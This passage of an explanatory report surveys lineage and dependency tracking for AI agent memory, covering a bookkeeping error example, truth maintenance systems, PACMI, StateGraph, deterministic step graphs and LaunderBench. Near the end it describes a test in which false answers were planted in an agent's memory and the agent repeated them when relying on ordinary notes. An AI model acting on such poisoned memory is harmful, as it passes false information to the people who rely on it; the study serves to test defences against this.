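| Summary, version 3 | Spreadsheet, version 12; second-quarter report, version 1 | 2 October, 14:05 | AI agent: compare the quarters | "$134,700, up 12%" |
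| Investor report, version 1 | Summary, version 3 | 3 October, 11:30 | Colleague: round to the nearest thousand | "about $135,000" |

On 6 October the bookkeeper notices that somebody entered a $2,700 order twice, and deletes the duplicate. The September orders are now at version 8907. To find the affected copies, a program starts with a set A that contains only version 8841 of the orders, and repeats one step until nothing new turns up:

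A ← A ∪ {every item made from something in A}.

The first pass adds the September total, and the next three add the spreadsheet, the summary and the investor report. A search for the wrong total, 48,400, would have found at most the spreadsheet, because that number doesn't appear in the summary or the investor report. The corrected values are $45,700 for September, $132,000 for the quarter, a 10% rise instead of 12%, and "about $132,000" in the investor report.

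An affected copy can still be right. If the duplicate order had been for $100, the quarter's total would have been $134,600, and "about $135,000" would still have been correct. A program can redo the steps in order and stop wherever the result is unchanged. It can do this by itself for the script and the spreadsheet, but an agent or a person has to revise the sentence in the summary.

The version number in the first row covers only the September orders. If it covered the whole database, every new order in October would flag the investor report. Ren and Zhang's derivation certificates are narrow for the same reason.

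### Withdrawing conclusions when their grounds fail

Artificial-intelligence researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1970s. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, from 1979, stored the justifications for each of a program's beliefs, so that the program could withdraw a belief when its justification failed. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on changing beliefs, counts it among the early systems with sophisticated tracking of dependencies. In simplified form, the system accepts a conclusion if

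at least one of its justifications has only accepted premises.

Suppose an agent has concluded from the revenue figure that the shop had its best quarter ever. When the figure is withdrawn, the system also withdraws the conclusion and anything that depends on it. If the shop's accountant has reached the same conclusion from separate records, the conclusion stands because it still has a second justification. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) stresses that withdrawing the evidence for an answer doesn't make the answer false. *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System* (Falkenhainer, 2013) describes an extension in which beliefs have probabilities instead of being either accepted or not.

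Several systems from 2026 apply the idea to the memory of AI agents. One of them, PALIMPSEST, by Christian Leiva Beltran, works with a stream of reports. According to Ren and Zhang, it retracts the beliefs derived from a report when that report is withdrawn.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a truth maintenance system for notes in ordinary language. Suppose an agent notes that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, concludes from this that the hotel suits a trip, and decides to recommend it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the decision as historical, meaning that the agent should use the decision mainly for questions about the past. Notes that don't depend on the old one stay active, even if their wording is similar.

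PACMI keeps the text of every note, and in the researchers' test it answered all questions about the past correctly. A method that rewrote outdated notes answered 42% of them correctly, because it had erased the old values.

The test had 100 invented cases with three questions each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the answers. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Tracking dependencies accounted for less than half of that advantage. When the researchers stopped PACMI from passing changes along to dependent notes, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A separate step that looks for outdated assumptions in the user's question mattered much more. Without it, errors on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption rose from 3 to 50.

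The test's design may partly explain the small effect of tracking. Each case had only six old notes and the model received up to five items at a time, so it nearly always saw the new fact anyway. The researchers also supplied the correct links between notes, which an agent would normally have to work out itself, and the links formed the same two-link chain every time.

### Working out links that nobody recorded

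StateGraph, a later system from a team with several of the same members, infers the links. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user is free on Friday afternoon, so an agent concludes that a 3 p.m. meeting is possible and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The message contradicts the note about being free but doesn't mention the meeting.

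StateGraph first looks for pairs of notes that might be linked, using signs such as a shared event or the word "because". For each pair, it uses a model to assess whether the second note would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If not, StateGraph stores a strict link. When the first note later becomes invalid, StateGraph withdraws the second unless independent support remains. If the first note only contributes to the second, StateGraph marks the second as uncertain instead.

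The researchers tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 50 cases they had written. The score in this table combines the share of a method's withdrawals that were needed and the share of needed withdrawals that it made. Over-invalidation measures how much still-valid information a method withdrew.

| Method | Score | Over-invalidation |
|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 79.5 | 5.2% |
| StateGraph without the hypothetical question | 65.9 | 19.0% |
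| StateGraph without following links | 45.6 | 7.0% |
| CUPMem | 64.3 | 10.6% |
| Model rereads the history, no stored links | 46.7 | 29.0% |

Here, unlike in the PACMI test, much of the benefit seems to come from the links. StateGraph's lead over CUPMem was also larger when a change had to pass through three or more links (75.1 against 49.1) than through one (82.7 against 75.8). But there were only 10 to 15 cases of each length, and the researchers ran no significance tests and kept no record of how many times they ran each method.

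StateGraph's search for possible links found only 62.5% of the real ones, so a more complete search might help. The same model proposes the links and checks them, so it can make the same mistake twice. On STALE, the benchmark of changes that users only imply, StateGraph scored 52.0% and CUPMem 51.7%, practically the same. The dependency links in StateMem had similarly mixed results, so the evidence for inferred links comes mainly from one small benchmark designed to require them.

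### Preventing errors, not only finding them

Finding every copy of a wrong figure is useful, but it would be better if the copies never went wrong. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, tested whether lineage can help with this. They work at the company ThruWire. In their system, a program divides a piece of work into steps, each of which produces a document and may read only the documents listed for it. Each step v has an identifier

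k(v) = h(instructions for v, inputs of v, identifiers of the steps that v depends on),

where h is a hash. If the identifier is the same as before, the program reuses the saved document. If it has changed, the program runs the step again, along with any later steps that depend on it.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to maintain a policy memo about expanding medical appointments by video, along with the working documents behind it. In the first task, they updated a document about recruiting staff, which the memo didn't depend on. The lineage system left the memo unchanged in all three runs. An ordinary agent, which received the old memo and the current source material, rewrote the memo every time and added irrelevant recruitment material in two of the three runs. When the researchers also told it what had changed, it added such material in all three.

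In the second task, the researchers added a rule to the criteria for the memo's recommendation that the expansion must not cost extra in its first year. Every system put the new rule into the memo, but only the lineage system kept the memo fully consistent with the working documents, scoring 1.0 against 0.5 for the ordinary agents. Somebody who checked only the memo would have seen no difference between the systems. The lineage system also took about twice as long, because it had to rewrite several documents in order.

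This is direct evidence that lineage can prevent errors, though it comes from two tasks with three runs each. The first task's result follows from the design, since a program that reuses a saved file can't introduce mistakes into it. The lineage system also received a correct map of which documents depended on which, and the ordinary agents did not. The experiment doesn't test how well the method works when the map is wrong, or whether people would keep it up to date.

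### A correct trail to a poor source

A complete trail can still lead back to a source that is wrong. If the bookkeeper in the revenue example had never noticed the duplicate order, every figure would have been wrong even though every lineage record was correct. A trail can, however, show that several apparent sources are actually one.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models present an invented claim as established when several pages repeat it from one weak source. In one case, several web pages state that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but all of them depend on one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Across 100 such cases, seven of the twelve models tested presented the claim as established 29% to 96% of the time, with GPT-4o-mini the worst. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5% of cases. These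 five still accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that had independent sources, so they weren't just cautious about everything.

Showing a model where a weakly sourced claim came from was often not enough to stop it from presenting the claim as established. GPT-4o-mini still did so in 22 of 30 cases when it received a map of which page cited which, but never when it was also told that the claim depended on one weak source.

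A model can also reach the right conclusion but fail to pass it on to the next step, as the agents in the discount negotiation failed to pass on the manager's hesitation. GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 weak claims correctly when asked directly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own judgement as a label reduced this number to 3.

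Lineage therefore seems to reduce errors most when a program or a capable model turns it into an explicit verdict and passes that on. But the verdict has to be right. In the researchers' most successful test, four cheaper models received a correct verdict each time, and they presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

Agents may also never open the trail, as Nakayashiki found with the outdated ban on discounts. Nakayashiki repeated the study with ten more models, nearly all from companies not in the original, and got a similar result. When the models chose which records to open, 92 of 250 decisions agreed with the current record, compared with 247 when Nakayashiki made sure they saw the relevant one.

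### Missing, false and outdated trails

Lineage includes only what people and programs report. If a colleague reads the investor report and types "$135,000" into a slide, the lineage has no record of the slide, and the search from the corrected order won't find it. An agent's harness can log every file the agent opens, but a check based on that log, like STORM's version check, would also flag changes to files that didn't affect the agent's work. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a more precise method that traces an agent's output sentence by sentence. It works from outside the model, needs no extra model calls and takes seconds per turn.

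Having the agent write its own record is riskier, because the record can be wrong like any other text the agent writes. Jiao and colleagues asked models to label each person in a chain of reports as an eyewitness, someone who heard it from the eyewitness, or someone who heard it later. Even with the whole chain spelled out, GPT-4o-mini labelled 41 of 60 later reports as coming straight from the eyewitness. In an agent's record, this error would make information look closer to its source than it is.

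A program can catch some false records by checking whether the stored answer follows from the stored evidence. Ren and Zhang planted false answers beside intact evidence in the memory for eight tasks, and their program rejected all of them before the agent could use them. When the agent used ordinary notes instead, it gave the planted answer every time on the tasks that asked a question. The program would not catch a false answer if the agent had also recorded false evidence to match it. Only a live check could then expose the error.

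A change outside the system also doesn't show up in the trail. Suppose a customer's bank reverses a $500 payment from September, but nobody enters this in the shop's database. The September orders stay at version 8907, so the search for affected copies never starts. Ren and Zhang point out that PACMI and PALIMPSEST have the same limitation, because they act only when new evidence or a retraction arrives. The tianpan.co post recommends change feeds, in which a source sends a message whenever one of its records changes and a program marks the notes that depend on that record. The shop could do this if its bank offers such a feed. Otherwise, a program has to look up the payment again before anyone relies on the figure.
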